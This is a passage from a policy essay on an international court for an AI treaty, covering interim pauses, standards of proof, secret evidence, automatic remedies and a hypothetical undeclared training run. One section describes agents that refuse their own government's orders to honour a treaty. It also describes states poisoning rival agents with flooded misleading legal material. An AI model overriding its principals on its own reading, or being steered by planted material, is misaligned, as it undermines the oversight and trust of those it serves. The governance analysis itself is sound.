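| Court | Interim orders, breaches and remedies, and whether the other two bodies have exceeded their powers | Where the limits should be |
| Council | Changes to the limits, exemptions and extra sanctions | Whether a particular state is guilty |

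Each of the three bodies might wait for another to act. The treaty could prevent this by setting a fixed date for every step, which would then go ahead unless someone with the authority to stop it did. For example, an inspection would not need the council's approval, and the court could begin its hearing even if the inspectors' report was late.

The council could keep the power to lift a pause as its one check on the judges. If it had 15 members, and the accuser and the accused could not vote, lifting a pause might require 12 of the remaining 13 votes. This would slightly weaken the court's independence, but a great power could not gather 12 votes from its allies alone, and governments may be more willing to accept a court if they can correct its worst mistakes.

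### How sure the judges must be

Under the halt formula, the right threshold depends on the harm an order would do if it were wrong. Judges can't calculate this threshold reliably in every case, so the treaty could set a standard for each type of order.

| Order | Standard of proof |
|---|---|
| Preserve records | Credible information |
| Pause for 14 days | A serious possibility of a breach |
| Extend the pause | A breach is more likely than not, or the accused is blocking the inspectors |
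| Find a breach and impose a final remedy | Clear and convincing evidence |

Suppose 5 per cent of undeclared data centres hide a forbidden training run. A pattern of power lines and cooling equipment appears at 80 per cent of those sites and at 10 per cent of the innocent ones. A site with the pattern then has about a 30 per cent chance of hiding a forbidden run, which might justify a short pause but not a judgment. A second clue of the same strength would raise the probability to 77 per cent, but only if it were independent of the first. High electricity bills would not be independent of the pattern, because any large computer needs both power and cooling.

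Judges will disagree about what counts as a "serious possibility". If they had to give a rough percentage in their reasons, their disagreement would at least be visible, and later panels could check whether earlier ones had been too cautious or too quick.

### Secret evidence

The accuser's best evidence will often come from national technical means or from a spy. If the accuser shows it to the accused, the accused learns what to hide next time. If the accuser withholds it, the accused can complain that the charge is too vague to answer, as Russia did over its missile.

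The World Court faced a refusal of this kind in the *Corfu Channel* case. In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and 44 sailors died. Britain sued Albania, which argued that the ships had no right to be there. The judges asked Britain for its naval orders, known as XCU, which might have revealed the purpose of the voyage. Britain refused, citing naval secrecy, and its witnesses would not answer questions about the orders. In its 1949 judgment the court drew no conclusion from the refusal and ruled that the voyage had been lawful. The legal scholar Anthony Carty later found the orders in British archives and argued that they undermined Britain's account.

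The same judges were stricter about proof that Albania knew of the mines. Britain could not prove who had laid them. Because Albania alone controlled its coast, the court allowed Britain "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence", as long as the inferences left no reasonable doubt. Naval experts sent by the court to the site reported that a normal lookout would have noticed the minelaying. The court held Albania responsible for failing to warn the ships.

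An AI court could use the reasoning about Albania against a state that controls a suspected data centre. But it should not copy the earlier court's leniency towards Britain, because governments will withhold records if they face no penalty for doing so. The treaty should let judges count an unjustified refusal against the state that makes it. Some refusals will protect real secrets, so the state must have a safe way to show its documents before judges can hold a refusal against it. In 1997 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia ruled that Croatia could not withhold military papers simply by citing national security. It suggested that a single judge could examine sensitive papers in private, without a transcript, and return any that were irrelevant.

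Intelligence from the accuser needs different treatment. In February 1993 the IAEA showed its board American satellite photographs of North Korean nuclear sites in a closed session, which persuaded the board to back the agency's demand for access. The next month North Korea announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the inspectors did not get in. Using intelligence to guide inspections is still sound where a state admits inspectors. The intelligence directs them to a building, they collect evidence there, and the court bases its judgment on that evidence, so the intelligence report need never enter the case.

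Judges should also be wary of intelligence reports that nobody has checked. In 2003, the US Secretary of State, Colin Powell, told the UN Security Council that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories. The claim was based mainly on one informant, who later admitted lying.

If the accused state keeps inspectors out, intelligence may be the only evidence. Britain and Canada let security-cleared lawyers, called special advocates, challenge secret evidence on behalf of a person who can't see it. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2009 that the person must still be told enough to give the advocate useful instructions. So a state accused of secret training should be told the place, the dates and the rough amount of computing, and advocates from neutral countries could test the rest. Even then, a final judgment shouldn't depend mainly on evidence the accused hasn't seen, though an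 order for a 14-day pause could rest on it because the court can soon correct a mistake.

Trade secrets are easier to protect. In the WTO cases over Airbus and Boeing, lawyers read the most sensitive figures on isolated computers in locked rooms. Inspectors could similarly test a model inside the laboratory and take away only the results. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that constraints on AI development and deployment can be verified, reported and independently audited. If they are right, routine audits would supply much of a court's evidence before any dispute began, and fewer cases would depend on evidence from spies.

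### Remedies that need no vote

A violator should not keep what it gained. The court could order it to seal the forbidden model and any model built from it, and could keep the chips idle for twice as long as the unlawful run lasted. This remedy would be incomplete, because researchers would still remember what they learned, but it would do more than the WTO's, which leaves past gains untouched.

The Iran–United States Claims Tribunal, which Posner and Yoo give as an example of a dependent tribunal, had an unusually effective way to collect money. Under the 1981 agreement that created it, $1 billion of frozen Iranian assets went into a security account that paid awards to American claimants. Iran promised to refill the account whenever it fell below $500 million. Successful claimants could therefore be paid without Iran's cooperation on each award or a vote by any council.

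AI treaty members could make similar deposits to cover penalties and compensate the victims of wrongful pauses. For a more serious breach, the treaty could require chip suppliers to stop deliveries ten days after a state missed the court's deadline, unless 12 council members voted to let them continue. The treaty should also name the officials who would supervise the ban, so that no state could block their appointment, as Russia and China did with the UN committee on Iran.

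Automatic penalties would take effect even when the court had made a mistake, so they should be limited to reversible measures, such as suspending deliveries and sealing buildings. Deleting a model or destroying chips should require a final judgment and time for the losing state to point out errors.

### Reviewing an attack

A government that bombs a data centre will claim that it had no choice. The World Court examined such a claim in the *Oil Platforms* case, over American attacks on Iranian platforms in 1987 and 1988. It required the United States to prove that Iran had attacked first, found the evidence insufficient, and rejected the argument that the strikes were necessary for American security. Iran still received no compensation, because the court found that the strikes had not broken the commercial treaty under which Iran had sued. The judgment came in 2003, 11 years after Iran filed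 the case.

An AI treaty could give its court explicit jurisdiction over attacks between members and a much shorter deadline for ruling on them. The attacker would have to show that it had first asked for an interim order, or explain why it could not wait 48 hours for one. It would submit its evidence within five days, and the judges would rule within 60 days. If they found the attack unlawful, the attacker would pay for the damage.

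Countries outside the dispute should also be able to bring claims. Stauffacher reports that attacks on data centres in the Gulf in June 2026 disrupted banking, transport and logistics in neighbouring states that had no part in the fighting. A frightened government might ignore the court and attack anyway. But its allies would know within two months whether its evidence was sound, and some might want to know that before offering support.

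### Treaties that AI agents must obey

A treaty might secure some compliance without penalties. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes that states build their AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) to refuse any instruction that would breach a chosen treaty. An agent in charge of a data centre would refuse to start a training run that the treaty forbids, even if its government ordered it to.

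The agent would first have to interpret the treaty, by default using the rules in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which are based on the ordinary meaning of the words, their context and the treaty's purpose. Two agents could follow these rules and still disagree. For example, an American agent might add together the stages of the two-stage training run, while a Chinese agent might count them separately. *Treaty-Following AI* predicts that states will want agents to prefer defensible readings that favour their own side.

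Governments might also try to corrupt a rival's agents by flooding the internet with misleading legal material. The article mentions a pro-Russian network that published up to 10,000 news articles a day. Tests later found that leading chatbots repeated false narratives at least a third of the time.

Its solution is to treat an agent's interpretation as an internal check that binds no other state, and to leave the final word to independent human experts. The Vienna Convention also lets states agree on special meanings for a treaty's terms, and states could have the court apply them. If the court published its rulings in a secure register that every agent had to consult, a decision on two-stage runs could take effect around the world within hours. A mistaken decision would spread just as fast, so urgent rulings should expire unless the full bench confirms them.

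The treaty would also have to make states responsible for what their AI agents do. Lawyers disagree about whether existing law attributes an autonomous program's acts to the state that uses it, so a government could blame the software to avoid responsibility. A clause covering every AI system under a state's jurisdiction or control would remove that defence.

### Three cheaper alternatives

Governments may not want to pay for a new court or give it so much power. *International AI Institutions* notes strong trends in world politics toward extending existing rules and bodies instead of creating new ones. Three alternatives would need less money or less trust.

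| | Fact-finding panel | Standing arbitration | World Court chamber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | A report | A binding award | A binding judgment |
| Power to halt work | None | Yes, if the treaty grants it | Yes |
| Who chooses the members | All treaty members, in advance | Each side chooses some, and the rest are neutral | The World Court, after consulting both sides |
| Main weakness | The accused can carry on | Some arbitrators may act as advocates | Slow procedure and no recusal of nationals |

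A fact-finding panel would suit disputes in which an honest state only needs a believable way to clear itself. It must be able to start investigating without fresh consent from the states involved. A standing commission of 15 experts has been available since 1991 to investigate breaches of the laws of war, but nobody gave it a case until 2017, when it examined an explosion that had killed a paramedic working with international monitors in Ukraine.

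Standing arbitration comes closest to a full court. The Iran–United States tribunal had three members from each country and three from elsewhere, and it dealt with nearly 4,000 cases, even though two Iranian members physically attacked a Swedish colleague in 1984. Arbitration can also be fast. The Stockholm Chamber of Commerce aims to appoint an emergency arbitrator within 24 hours, and the arbitrator should decide within five days of receiving the case. An AI treaty could keep several emergency arbitrators on call.

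Using a chamber of the World Court would require only a clause in the treaty, not a new institution. But the court created a seven-judge chamber for environmental cases in 1993 and stopped electing members to it in 2006, because no state had ever used it. Only states can appear before the World Court, and its statute lets judges hear their own countries' cases. Changing the statute requires ratification by two-thirds of UN members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. Emergency arbitrators would be better for disputes that may last only days. Washington and Beijing would probably find a fact-finding panel easier to accept than a World Court chamber or emergency arbitrators.

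### A hypothetical case

Suppose states A and B both belong to an AI treaty with a full court. The treaty limits training runs to 10²⁴ FLOP and requires members to declare any run above 10²² FLOP. A's satellites show new power lines and cooling equipment at an undeclared site in B, and A complains. A doesn't know that the site has 950 advanced chips and that a training run began there four days before the complaint. At its current speed, the run will pass the limit on the eighth day after the complaint.

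| Step | Deadline after the complaint | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| A duty judge orders B to preserve its records | 12 hours | B acknowledges the order |
| B answers the accusation | 36 hours | B claims the site forecasts the weather |
| Three duty judges decide on a pause | 48 hours | They see a 30 per cent chance of a breach and order a 14-day pause |
| Inspectors enter the site | 72 hours | They find the chips idle and copy the logs |
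| Inspectors report | Day 10 | The logs show a training run and no forecasts |
| Judges extend or lift the pause | Day 16 | They extend it |
| Full bench gives judgment | Day 60 | B broke the duty to declare the run |
| B carries out the remedy | Day 70 | B seals the model, and the site comes under monitoring |

The pause stops the run at about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, half the limit. If the judges took five weeks to issue an interim order, as the Law of the Sea Tribunal usually does, the run would reach 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

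B might instead have been telling the truth about using the site for weather forecasts. The inspectors could confirm this within a day or two and the judges could lift the pause by day 5, though the site would still have breached any treaty duty to declare large clusters. A's deposit would cover the cost of the lost forecasts. The judges could reduce that cost from the start by letting B run essential forecasts on a few chips that the inspectors could watch.

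Now suppose B ignores the pause and refuses to admit the inspectors. With the refusal rates assumed earlier, this raises the chance of forbidden training from 30 to about 44 per cent, which is still too low for a judgment on the training itself. But refusing access is a separate breach, and nobody needs to enter the building to prove it. The duty judges could rule on it by day 7 and give B until day 10 to open the site. If B missed that deadline, chip deliveries to it would stop automatically on day 20.

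The run would have passed the limit on day 8. If B were a small country that imported its chips and relied on foreign engineers, it might well give in within weeks. If B were the United States or China, it could probably carry on for much longer, and A, by then more suspicious, would have to decide whether to keep waiting. The court should therefore make it easy for B to return to compliance, by restoring deliveries within a day of the inspectors' entry. If B let them in on day 30, they would find a model trained with about 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, almost three times the limit, and the judges could still order B to seal it before anyone used it.
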